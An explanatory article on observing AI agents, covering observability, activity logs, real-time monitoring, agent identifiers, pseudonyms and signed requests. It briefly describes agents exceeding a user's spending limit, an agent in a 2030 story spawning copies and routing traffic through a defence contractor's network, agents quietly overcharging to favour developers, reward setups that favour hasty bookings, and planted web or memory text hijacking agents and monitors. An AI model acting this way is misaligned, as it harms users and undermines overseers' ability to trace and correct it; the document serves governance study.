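# Observing AI agents: identifiers, activity logs and disclosure of rewards

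## What it means to observe an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools or services, with little human direction. Most agents today are built around a large language model, which takes in and produces text, and other software connects the model to a web browser, a payment service or a code editor. People use agents to book travel, buy goods, write programs and send messages, usually without watching each step. Observing an agent means finding out what it did and why, either while it runs or afterwards. Engineers need this information to repair agents, and users, courts and regulators need it to decide who should be held responsible for the results.

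An agent works in a loop. The model receives a person's instruction and a description of the available tools, then writes out its reasoning about what to do next (the reasoning trace, also known as chain of thought). It then writes a tool call, a short structured request such as a hotel search with a city and two dates. The surrounding software sends the request to the outside service and adds the result to the model's input. The model runs again on the longer input, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

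Several parties are involved in this loop. The developer trains the model or builds the software around it, and the deployer runs the agent and offers it to users. One company may do both, but Microsoft, for example, put OpenAI's systems into its own products without having developed them (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents*). The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, usually the user. A tool provider runs an outside service that the agent calls, such as a booking site, and a compute provider supplies the hardware. Each running copy of an agent is an agent instance, with its own instructions, memory and permissions, so two instances of one product can behave differently.

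These parties see different amounts of an agent's activity. The deployer can in principle read every input and output, though it may choose not to store them. The tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. The user often sees little more than the final message.

### A booking that goes wrong

A user asks an agent for a flight and a hotel for less than 600 euros in total. The agent finds the flight itself and passes the hotel search to a sub-agent, another agent that takes on part of the task. A different company runs this sub-agent, which books a non-refundable room for 900 euros.

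The first question is which agent acted, because the request the booking site received could have come from a person, the user's agent or the sub-agent. The second is what each agent did. The user's agent may have left the price limit out of its message, or the sub-agent may have received the limit and exceeded it, and the booked room would be the same in either case. The third is why the agents acted as they did. The model may have mistaken 600 euros for a nightly limit, or someone may have planted text in the hotel's web page to steer agents towards more expensive rooms. The agent's behaviour also depends on what it was trained to pursue, which could be low prices, satisfied users or just completed bookings. The last question is who can check the answers, since two companies hold the records and each would prefer the other to be at fault.

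*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, discusses a similar mishap. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before purchases, the user could have not let the agent spend money, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Since any of the four could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and a party that had no reasonable way to prevent it may end up being blamed. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. The hotel case has two deployers and possibly two developers, so finding the accountable party takes more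 evidence.

### What reward does to an agent

Developers shape much of an agent's behaviour by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and score. In the formulation given by Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, at each step $t$ the system takes an action $a_t$, makes an observation $o_t$ of its environment and receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. A policy $\pi$ turns the history of observations into a probability for each possible action. Training looks for the policy that maximises $\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t r_t$, where $H$ is the last step that counts and the discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much a later reward is worth. For a language model, the observations are the conversation so far and the actions are the stretches of text it produces. Suppose a developer gives a booking agent a reward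 of 1 for a completed booking and nothing for a low price, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A booking at step 5 is worth 0.59 and one at step 10 only 0.35, so training favours the first available room over a longer search for a cheaper one, even if nobody intended that. The scoring takes place in training and affects the finished agent only through the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so a record of one hotel booking will not contain the scoring rule that shaped them.

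### Observability

Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term "observability" around 1960 in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. A system is observable if someone who knows its equations can infer its internal state from its outputs. For example, the state of a cart rolling along a rail at constant speed consists of two numbers, its position and its speed. An instrument that reads the position makes the cart observable, because two readings a second apart also give the speed. A speedometer does not make it observable, because carts at the 3-metre and 300-metre marks produce the same readings if they roll equally fast.

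Let $x$ be the state, a list of $n$ numbers, let $Ax$ be the state one second later, and let $Cx$ be the reading. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ has rank $n$, which means that the readings give $n$ independent equations for the $n$ unknowns. The position instrument gives the rows $(1\;0)$ and then $(1\;1)$, which are independent, but the speedometer gives $(0\;1)$ twice. More readings of the wrong quantity do not help. The same is true of agents, where a million lines of network traffic may not show whether a price limit ever reached the sub-agent.

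Software engineers use the term "observability" more loosely. In *Mind the Metrics* (2025) it means inferring a system's internal states from its logs, metrics and traces, which for a language model include prompts, outputs, timings and intermediate reasoning where available. For agents, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds every tool call, every memory read or write, and traces that link each action to its cause. Observability here means how far an outsider can work out what an agent did and why from the information it gives off. This is weaker than Kálmán's notion because nobody has equations for a language model like those for the cart, so conclusions about why an agent acted are less certain.

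What an outsider can observe also depends on who they are. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sorts monitoring methods into five layers. Methods in the layer closest to the model read its internal activations, which requires access to the model itself that a hotel or a traveller will not have. Behavioural monitoring does not need this access, and a separate model can do it.

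*AgentSight* (2025) describes a gap in what deployers can observe, even with full access to their own machines. Tools that record prompts and reasoning capture the agent's apparent intention but miss what happens outside the agent's process, for instance in another program the agent has started. Tools that record operating-system calls capture those effects but do not show whether the task is harmless or malicious. For example, an instruction and the payment it leads to can each look ordinary when recorded without the other.

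Sub-agents spread the evidence across more logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a single system in which five agents each write their own log, so following a request from one agent to the next means joining the logs. Passing a shared trace reference along with the request would make this easier. In the hotel case, two companies would have to agree on the reference beforehand and then open their logs to each other.

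### Neighbouring notions

Writers on AI use five other words alongside observability, sometimes interchangeably. They come apart once one applies them to the 900-euro room.

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) notes that transparency can simply mean that information is available. A deployer can be transparent in this sense by publishing the name of its model, its test results and a long usage policy. It still provides very little observability if the user has no way to learn what happened to the money. Explainability means that people can understand why a system produced a particular output. If the sub-agent ranks rooms by a published formula that favours high review scores, anyone can explain why an expensive room came first. But the ranking is not traceable if the company kept no records, because nobody can show that this version of the formula was running on the day.

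*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Traceability doesn't guarantee explainability, since an investigator might have every message and model version in the chain and still not know why the model chose that room. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) treats traceability as a possible minimum where full explainability is out of reach, which fits language models rather well. Auditability goes further because it lets a third party check the system, before or after the event, so a deployer that keeps perfect logs but shows them to no one has traceability without auditability.

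Accountability is a relation between people or institutions. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), following Bovens, describes it as the relation between an actor and a forum to which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. *FunnelAudit* (2026) adds that the relation needs an object, a standard and a forum with defined authority. A booking can be auditable without anyone being accountable for it. An auditor could establish that the user's agent dropped the price limit, but the user might still have nowhere to take the finding because the terms of service put every purchase at the user's own risk. Conversely, a law could make deployers answer in court for every purchase above a user's stated limit, whether or not anyone can reconstruct how it happened.

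*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* places these notions in a sequence: explainability is part of transparency, which contributes to traceability, auditability and finally accountability. This is a reasonable account of how the earlier properties usually help achieve the later ones, but they are not prerequisites. *FunnelAudit*, for example, mentions cryptographic systems that allow an audit with hardly any transparency, by proving that an agreed audit ran on particular data and models without revealing either.

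### The case for visibility

Proposals to document deployed AI systems predate the current wave of agents. In 2022, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* and then Gilbert and colleagues proposed that designers keep a regularly updated document on what a learning system optimises. They argued that deployed systems change through retraining and through people's reactions to them, so a description written at launch goes out of date. Such a document describes a system's design and its behaviour over time, but would not by itself show who booked a given room.

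The OpenAI white paper of 2023 came closer to addressing single actions. Shavit and colleagues list seven practices: testing whether an agent suits the task, restricting its actions and requiring approval for important ones, giving it cautious default behaviour, making its activity legible to the user, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable to someone, and keeping the ability to shut down the agent and its sub-agents. For legibility, they suggest that deployers show users the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions. A ledger slows the agent down less than a request for approval at every step, but actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first. Booking a non-refundable room does not meet this condition, and the ledger would only have told the user about the loss afterwards.

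In OpenAI's paper, the monitor is another AI system that reads the agent's reasoning and actions as they come. Using the same model for both jobs may double the running cost, and planted text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor. For attribution, the paper proposes an identifier for each agent instance, comparable to a business registration. The identifier would be optional in many settings, but banks and other third parties could demand it when the stakes are high. OpenAI presents the paper as a first draft and lists open questions for every practice. It is itself a developer and deployer, and it makes no firm recommendation on how to divide accountability.

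Chan and colleagues made the general argument the following year. They define visibility as information about who uses AI agents, where, how and why. Visibility is broader than observability as defined above because it also covers, for example, how many agents operate in finance or recruitment. The argument starts with delegation. An agent that replaces a person at each step can take several consequential actions before any human notices. Societies already have checks on delegation between people, such as staff reviews and audited accounts for shareholders. Testing agents before release cannot replace such checks, because users and deployers later add tools, retrain the model or change its instructions.

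Some possible harms from AI agents are easy to picture, such as a criminal using an agent for work that once took expertise, or an institution relying on an agent for decisions it handles badly. Others would go unnoticed by anyone who looked at one case at a time. A hiring agent that screens, interviews and selects candidates for years could entrench a bias that appears only in figures from many companies. Agents might also quietly favour their developers. For example, an AI travel agent could steer every customer to a room that costs 4 per cent more than necessary, and few would complain.

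Groups of agents create further risks. Chan and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading algorithms fell into a destabilising feedback loop, and they expect agents that share an underlying model to share its weaknesses. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1 per cent of the time. The company can employ a few people to handle those failures, but they could not cope if every copy failed at once. Sub-agents add more points of failure, and Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created one.

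Much of this was prediction. The paper acknowledges that the agents of its day sometimes struggled with simple tasks, and the trading programs of 2010 were not agents like today's. The part about sub-agents depends least on forecasts because it requires only a task that passes from one company to another, as the hotel search does.

*Visibility into AI Agents* raises most of the serious objections to these measures. If agents do a large share of a person's business, information about the agents is information about the person, and it is easier to collect because it passes through a few deployers. Banks and shops that admit only agents from approved deployers would push users towards those deployers. People who run agents on their own hardware can leave the measures out. Chan's plain-language summary, which has the same title, adds that information does not reduce risk unless someone has the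 means to act on it. The paper does not call for immediate adoption, but asks for more research on the measures and their side effects.

### Monitoring and logging

The three measures are agent identifiers, which indicate that an agent is involved and sometimes which one; real-time monitoring; and activity logs. Monitoring and logging are easy to confuse because both use the same inputs and outputs. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer or tool provider can block or pause an action, and it does not require anyone to keep the data. An activity log is a record stored for later examination and cannot stop an action on its own. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging service, where a filter can delete an abusive message immediately whether or not the service keeps the chat history.

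Monitoring suits clear rules because the monitoring program has to decide immediately. A rule such as "Pause any purchase above the user's limit" would have prevented the 900-euro booking, provided the monitor covered the sub-agent's payment and had received the limit. Monitoring can also combine signals from several agents. For example, correlated price movements might point to collusion between sellers' agents, even if no agent breaks a rule when looked at alone.

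Any monitor of this sort would miss the 4 per cent overcharge, since each booking stays within its limit. To find it, someone would have to think of comparing stored records from many users over a long period. Chan and colleagues conclude that logs may have to be kept long after the agent they describe is gone, and that investigators may need to combine the logs of different agents when one continues another's work.

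Businesses that worry about confidential data have often asked for language models without stored logs, and some cloud providers offered this on condition that they could still monitor for abuse in real time. According to the 2024 paper, Google's version kept logs for 72 hours for practical reasons. Under terms like these, a traveller who discovered the hotel charge on a monthly card statement would usually ask for the record after it had been deleted.

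## What an agent identifier refers to

After the 900-euro booking, the hotel has a guest's name, a card payment and perhaps the internet address the request came from. An agent identifier could also show which agent was involved. "Which agent" can mean several things, because a single request involves a model, a product, a running copy of that product, a company and the person the request is made for.

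### What an identifier can name

Suppose the booking site forwards to the hotel whatever identifier came with the request. How useful that identifier is to the hotel depends on what it refers to.

| The identifier names | What the hotel can work out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| the presence of an agent | Software chose the room | Whose software it was |
| the model | Which language model chose the room, and that model's known weaknesses | Which of the many products using that model sent the request |
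| the product version | Which release of which booking agent, with its tools and standing instructions | Which of its running copies acted |
| the agent instance | Which running copy made the booking | Who runs that copy and for whom, unless the identifier links to this |
| the session | Which requests belong to one continuous exchange | Whether the same agent has visited before |
| the deployer | Which company to contact | Which of the company's agents acted |
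| the principal | For whom the agent acted | Which agent exceeded the price limit |

The name of a model identifies only part of an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model together with a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs the loop of planning and acting, and may pause it for a person's approval, while the scaffold gives the model tools and memory. Two booking agents that use the same model can therefore differ in whether they ask for approval before paying.

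Sub-agents make it harder to name the principal. The traveller is the principal of the user's agent, but the sub-agent takes its instructions from another company's software, and the company that runs the sub-agent may never learn who the traveller is. The guest's name on the booking may not be the principal's, since people also book rooms for relatives and colleagues.

Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, warns protocol designers against inferring one of these facts from another. A valid company identifier does not prove that a particular running agent acted, and a session identifier does not prove that anyone authorised the purchase. Bu's text is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and has no official standing so far.

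How much a service needs to know about an agent depends on the reason for identifying it. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) lists liability, security, commercial interests and better service for agents as possible reasons, some of which may not require identifying the agent. A hotel that wants to send agents a plain price list instead of a page of photographs only needs to know that the visitor is an agent. Flanagan also separates identity from permission, because a hotel that knows exactly which software sent a booking still has little idea whether the software was allowed to spend 900 euros.

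### Design choices and agent cards

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues don't specify the level an agent identifier should refer to. They ask designers to choose which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and how specific it is.

Which outputs carry an identifier depends partly on their format. A request to a booking site can carry one in a header, a short line of text that precedes the request itself. An image needs a watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture, which a determined user may be able to remove. A deployer might also mark only important outputs, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power. The sub-agent could then make 200 unmarked price searches and one marked booking. The mark would be enough to dispute the booking, but if a hotel page with planted text had misled the sub-agent during a search, the page's owner would have no mark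 connecting that visit to the purchase.

Who can act on an identifier depends on who can see it. For a payment, it could be visible to the bank, the seller, the company that runs the payment interface, or any combination of these. If only the bank sees the identifier, the seller cannot use it to report the agent. Chan and colleagues add that other agents may need to see it, because some risks arise only when agents interact.

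An identifier can point to a particular agent or show only that some agent took part. The second kind would satisfy a rule that agents must not pass for humans, and governments could use it to count how often agents operate in finance or medicine. Investigating a single incident, such as a bad booking, requires an identifier that points to the particular agent.

A specific identifier can also lead to further information, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. Part of the card would describe the underlying system, including its test results, previous incidents, training methods and the components it depends on. Another part would state who or what created the instance, its goal, its tools and permissions, whether it has a fixed lifetime, and how easily a person can oversee it. The card would give both the goal the user asked for and the goal the system appears to be pursuing. It would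 also name the parties involved, such as the user, the developers and the compute provider. Chan and colleagues suggest that the card should give more detail for riskier activities.

The goal entry might have prevented the 900-euro booking. If the sub-agent's card had contained the 600-euro limit for the whole trip, the booking site could have rejected the purchase automatically. This would have worked only if the user's agent had passed the limit on, which is disputed. Putting the limit on the card also shows the seller the most the buyer will pay. A hotel could then raise the price of a 300-euro room to whatever remained of the budget after the flight. A safer card would reveal the limit only to the bank or to a checking service that tells the seller whether the purchase is within it.

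The parts of a card also go out of date at different speeds. The developer's name may stay accurate for years, but the goal may change within minutes. Even the parts that rarely change need maintenance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. The paper also works out the idea of an identifier for single instances in more detail.

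### The proposal in *IDs for AI Systems*

An ID in this proposal consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters for one instance, and attributes, which are any useful facts about that instance. Chan and colleagues compare it to an aircraft's tail number. The number identifies one Boeing 747, but the records linked to it can include facts about all 747s.

They define an instance as a context window, the text that the model has in view, together with the user who started it. This is roughly one chat session. If the user regenerates an answer, the conversation splits into two branches, and each counts as an instance. The definition leaves out memory that persists between sessions, which causes problems in some of the cases below.

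The identifier has the form `system:instance`. A travel company might use `tripagent-4.2:8f31c7`, where the first half is common to every copy of that release and the second identifies a single instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with three attributes: a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. An ancestor is an instance that created this one or whose conversation it continues. In the hotel case, the sub-agent's ID would link to the ID of the user's agent, so the hotel could find out that two companies were involved.

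Existing identifiers do not reliably distinguish one agent from another. An API token, a kind of password that software presents to a service, usually identifies a user or a device at that one service. A user account does not distinguish between two agents that belong to the same user. Software can also send its own name with each request, but any attacker can copy that name.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recommendation agent that malfunctions and starts flooding discussion forums. Each forum can revoke the agent's token, but the agent can still move to other sites. If the agent has an ID, the forums can send complaints to its deployer, who can see that they concern the same instance and shut it down.

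In another scenario from Chan and colleagues, an agent creates sub-agents through several deployers and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call records, and the police follow the ancestor links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs might save the police time, since the police could also investigate by tracing internet addresses. The user could avoid IDs by choosing deployers that do not issue them, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without one.

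An ID is useful to a service, such as a hotel, only if the service knows that nobody has altered the ID, that its stated author issued it, and that it belongs to the instance making the request. Cryptographic signatures can help with all three, but they don't stop a deployer from signing a careless or false description. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people. Services could slow down requests that lack an ID but should still accept them.

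### When is it the same agent?

An identifier on a single request only has to pick out one thing, but an identifier used over several weeks also has to show whether two actions came from the same agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the questions of whether an agent is still the same after its memory moves to new hardware or software, and which copy is the original if someone makes two.

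Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, offer a definition that an engineer can check. At time $t$ the lasting part of an agent is $(I_t, M_t, B_t)$. Here $I$ is a stored description of who the agent is, including its name and values, $M$ is its private memory and unfinished work, and $B$ is its body, meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The language model, the harness and the computer are all replaceable. Let $v$ stand for the recorded version of each part. A simple move to a new model or machine then has to satisfy

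$$v_I(t+1)=v_I(t), \qquad v_B(t+1)=v_B(t), \qquad v_M(t)\preceq v_M(t+1),$$

where the last condition means that the new memory continues the old one and does not start afresh. Larger changes, such as new code, need separate authorisation.

Zhao and Zhao tested this on their own software. One agent kept its identity, memory and old task numbers when it changed computers, changed chat services and switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude. They claim only that the stored parts carried over correctly, and say explicitly that they do not claim the agent behaved the same afterwards.

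#### A model updated in the middle of a task

Suppose the user's agent searches for rooms on Monday, its deployer installs a new model overnight, and the agent makes the purchase on Tuesday. Zhao and Zhao would consider it the same agent. Under *IDs for AI Systems*, the first half of the identifier should change because the system has changed, although the user and the conversation have not. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper, reports a third position, held by Beckmann and Butlin, that a change of model ends the "virtual instance" even if the user's conversation continues.

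In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin ask where one AI mind ends and another begins, and they regard their evidence as preliminary, so their work is a poor basis for labelling bookings. One view they discuss groups many instances of a model into one mind if they show the same persona. An identifier based on that view would give thousands of unrelated purchases the same label. Someone investigating the hotel booking needs to know that Tuesday's purchase continued Monday's search and that a different model made it, since the new model may be the one that mistook 600 euros for a nightly limit. A stable instance identifier, with the model version recorded at every action, provides both facts.

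#### Two copies that share one memory

Copying an agent's files to a second server also copies its identifier. As Zhao and Zhao point out, the two copies then have equal claims to be the original, and if both continue the task, the traveller may end up with two rooms. Their system authorizes only one copy to act at a time and blocks the old copy before the new one starts. This relies on the cooperation of the people running the copies, so it can't stop a stolen copy that has working passwords.

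Chan and colleagues would give the copies separate IDs with a link to their common ancestor, reasoning that the copies no longer affect each other after the split. But copies that share a memory can still affect each other. One copy might wrongly note that the traveller accepts rooms up to 900 euros, and the other might read the note and book a room. The ID on the booking would correctly identify the copy that acted, but the mistake came from the other copy. To trace it, the memory has to record which copy wrote each entry.

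#### A sub-agent that outlives its parent

The user's agent reports a successful booking and shuts down. The sub-agent keeps watching prices and three weeks later moves the traveller to another room. The sub-agent's ancestor link leads to an instance that no longer exists, so the link is useful only if someone has kept the parent's ID and attributes. Chan and colleagues compare keeping this information to the requirement that banks keep records for fixed periods. The sub-agent's card should also name a deployer that can stop it, because the traveller may not know that it is still running.

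#### A new agent with an old agent's memory

Chan and colleagues tentatively recommend keeping the old ID when a user reopens a conversation that the deployer has saved, since earlier incidents may help explain later behaviour. A user can escape a bad record by pasting the old conversation into a new session, which gives the new instance the same information without the history of complaints. The deployer could detect such copying by comparing inputs across a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues would reserve this for high-stakes uses because it is intrusive.

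The same case can also arise innocently. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* warns that hostile text in an agent's memory can redirect its behaviour long afterwards. A traveller who switches to a new booking agent and brings the old memory along might import an instruction that a hotel's web page planted months earlier. As long as the resulting agent's ID links to its predecessor, an investigator can follow the link, so it matters little whether one calls it the same agent or a new one.

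#### Many agents on one account

A company might let forty agents book travel through one corporate account. The hotel can see which account to bill, but if one agent makes absurd bookings, it can only block the whole account, which also stops the other thirty-nine. The hotel also can't tell which agent was responsible, and Bu lists treating an account as evidence that a particular instance acted as a mistake. Separate instance identifiers solve this problem if the agents' deployers issue them. They may fail if the company combines the outputs of several deployers' models in its own software, because none of those deployers can see the combined agent.

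### The argument for unique identifiers

The case for giving each instance its own identifier can be set out in steps:

1. AI agents will sometimes cause harm for which a person or organisation should answer.
2. To decide who should answer, an investigator has to trace the harmful act to the instance that performed it.
3. Unique identifiers allow this where accounts, tokens and model names do not.
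4. From the instance, the investigator can reach a responsible party.
5. The costs to privacy and competition are acceptable.

If all of this is true, agents should carry unique identifiers at least when they do something consequential. Few people would dispute that agents can cause harm, but there is an objection to each of the other steps in the argument.

#### Would the principal's name be enough?

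*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. On that view, resolving the hotel dispute only requires deciding who pays. If the law made users pay for everything their agents bought, the traveller's name would be enough to decide that, and nobody would have to find out which copy of which agent had acted.

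Arbel and colleagues call this connection between an AI system's action and a human principal "thin identity". They point out that even thin identity requires some way of telling agents apart, because otherwise one agent's action might be attributed to another agent's principal. The objection is also strongest when there is only one agent. Srinivasan (2026), in a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, observes that agents increasingly divide a request among specialised agents from different companies, while the liability rules now being written assume a single agent. The traveller's name does not help anyone decide whether one company's agent dropped the price limit or another's ignored it. So the principal's name is enough to collect money under a fixed rule, but not to establish fault or to stop an agent that is still making bookings.

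Arbel and colleagues also argue that the law will have to penalize AI agents directly, for example by confiscating their assets, because even a careful owner cannot foresee everything an agent will do. They compare punishing only the owner to holding Walmart liable for an employee's murders and letting the employee go. Direct penalties require thick identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. Instance identifiers do not provide this, since seventeen copies with one common goal would have seventeen identifiers. The case for unique identifiers does not depend on this part of their argument, which assumes that agents have stable goals that penalties can influence. That assumption is far more speculative than the need to find out who lost a price limit.

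#### From the instance to a responsible party

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude, Anthropic's AI system, improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. The trail leads to something that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". Nobody claims it, and several of the other agents no longer exist.

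The label in the story names a product build at most, and any program could have used it. A verified instance identifier would be better evidence, but it would identify a person only if a deployer had recorded who started the instance and was willing to disclose it. People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer. Users might also lend their IDs to others, and Arbel and colleagues expect anyone who fears liability to prefer agents that are hard to trace. If an attacker uses someone else's ID, investigators will be led to an innocent person, so Chan and colleagues say an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation. Unique identifiers are therefore most useful for accidents and disputes among parties that keep honest records, like the two companies in the hotel case, and least useful against a competent criminal.

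#### Tracking and pseudonyms

An identifier that works across services also lets those services combine their records of an agent's activity. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, which advertisers use to track people across websites. The records of an agent that runs for months could reveal a lot about its user, even if its ID contained no name. Advertisers or political campaigns might then target the agent with messages to influence what it buys or recommends.

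Using an agent may also reveal more about a person than browsing does. Flanagan contrasts a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays below a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information, but several companies that see the same identifier could piece it together.

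One reply is to give the agent a different pseudonym at each service. The deployer keeps a secret key $k$ and computes

$$p_s = F_k(a, s),$$

where $a$ is the agent's internal identifier, $s$ is the name of the service, and $F$ is a keyed hash function, a calculation whose results look random to anyone without the key. The hotel might see the agent as `5c19` and the airline as `e07b`. The hotel gets `5c19` every time, so it can keep a history of the agent's bookings or block it after a bad one. If the hotel and the airline compare their lists, however, they find no match. The deployer can work out that both pseudonyms belong to the same agent and can disclose this when a court orders it to. OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for logging in to one website with an account from another, already offers this kind of pseudonym for people.

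The forum example still works under this scheme, because the deployer can connect the complaints even though each forum reports a different pseudonym. But the forums can no longer warn each other directly, so they depend more on the deployer to respond. In the hotel case, the company that runs the sub-agent would issue the pseudonym, and both companies would have to cooperate to trace the booking back to the traveller.

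Pseudonyms protect less when other details match across services. The traveller probably gives the airline and the hotel the same name and card number. An exact starting time or an unusual set of tools on the agent card could also identify the agent, as could an ancestor link that looks the same everywhere. Pseudonyms also hide nothing from the deployer. They address the objection fairly well for searches and price comparisons, where the agent doesn't need to give a name, but rather poorly for purchases.

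#### Who controls the registry?

Someone has to issue identifiers or keep the list of valid ones, and whoever does so can exclude people. The clearest example is the "A-corp" that Arbel and colleagues propose, a company that humans own and AI agents run. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. According to a summary of the proposal, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), founders would have to disclose the human owners, and later changes of ownership would go on public record. A public register of companies would contain less about individual users than a register of instances. But Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption will not be enough, and they suggest making A-corps mandatory at chokepoints such as access to US markets and computing power. An official with the power to strike a company off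 the register could then stop all of its agents at once.

Private control carries a similar risk. If banks and shops push users towards approved deployers, those users may have to accept excessive logging or poor support for smaller languages. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt as a possible model for a remedy. This non-profit automatically issues free certificates to websites, which helped make encrypted connections normal. A similar body could issue identifiers to people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, or having courts consider them when deciding liability instead of turning away agents that lack them.

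Let's Encrypt automatically checks that an applicant controls a web address, but not who the applicant is or whether they can be held to account. An equally open registry for agents would exclude hardly anyone, but the hotel could not rely on it to find a responsible party. A registry that verified each owner would be more useful to the hotel, but it would also have more power over who may use an agent. Requiring verified identifiers only for large payments and similar actions would reduce this conflict, although a 900-euro room may well be too small a payment to require one.

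## How an agent proves its identity and authority

An identifier helps the hotel only if nobody but the party it names could have attached it to the request. Most software on the web identifies itself with a user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names a browser or program. The sender can put anything in this line. The sub-agent that booked the 900-euro room could send the string of a Chrome browser, and a fraudster's script could send the sub-agent's string. A user-agent string is therefore a declared identity, which the recipient has to take on trust, while a proven identity comes with evidence that only the named party could have produced.

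An agent may send a misleading string without intending to deceive. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent may use Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, and may have to present itself as Chromium for pages to display correctly. Internet addresses are also weak evidence. An agent's company often rents its computers from a cloud provider, so the address identifies the provider instead of the company, and the address may have a bad reputation from an earlier user. A secret password for each website would be harder to fake, but an agent that visits thousands of websites would need an agreement with each one.

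### A signed request, step by step

Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, propose that agents sign their requests. They wrote the proposal for Web Bot Auth, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes.

RSA, a common signature scheme, can be shown with very small numbers. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key be 7. To sign the message 4, the agent raises it to the seventh power and takes the remainder after division by 33:

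$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16.$$

The signature is 16. Anyone with the public key can compute $16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$ and check that the result matches the message. If somebody changes the message to 5, the check fails because the result is still 4. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Real systems also sign a short digest of the text.

In the booking example, the procedure would run as follows:

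1. The company that runs the sub-agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a list on its own website. The web address of this list serves as the identifier.
2. The sub-agent's software signs parts of each request to the booking site. These include at least the name of the booking site and a pointer to the key list. The software also states when it signed, when the signature expires and which key it used.
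3. The booking site follows the pointer and downloads the key list over an encrypted connection. It can keep a copy, so later requests do not need another download.
4. The booking site picks the matching key and checks the signature and the expiry time. The request is then verified, invalid or, if the site could not get the key, unverified.

The booking site must also record which address supplied each key. Otherwise a fraudster could publish a key on his own website and visit the booking site once so that it stores the key. On a later visit, he could sign with the same key but name a well-known travel company's address. The booking site would then attribute the visit to the travel company, which would have no way of noticing.

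Another weakness is that the agent may sign only part of the request. If it signs only the minimum, anyone who observes the signature can reuse it for a different page or order at the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours and suggest that agents also sign the page and the type of request. The body of the request, where a booking form usually puts the room and the price, stays unprotected unless the agent adds a digest of it. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. The booking site could therefore hold a valid signature from the sub-agent without being able to prove that the sub-agent ordered the 900-euro room rather than a cheaper one.

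If someone steals the private key, the company can only remove the public key from its list. Sites that have stored a copy of the list will continue to accept the stolen key until they refresh their copy, which could take a day with the settings in one of the draft's examples.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the named address signed the protected parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. It also does not show why the agent made the request. A sub-agent that mistakes 600 euros for a nightly limit still produces valid signatures, as does one following text planted in a hotel's web page. The software using the key could also have changed, and proving which program was running requires separate evidence, called attestation.

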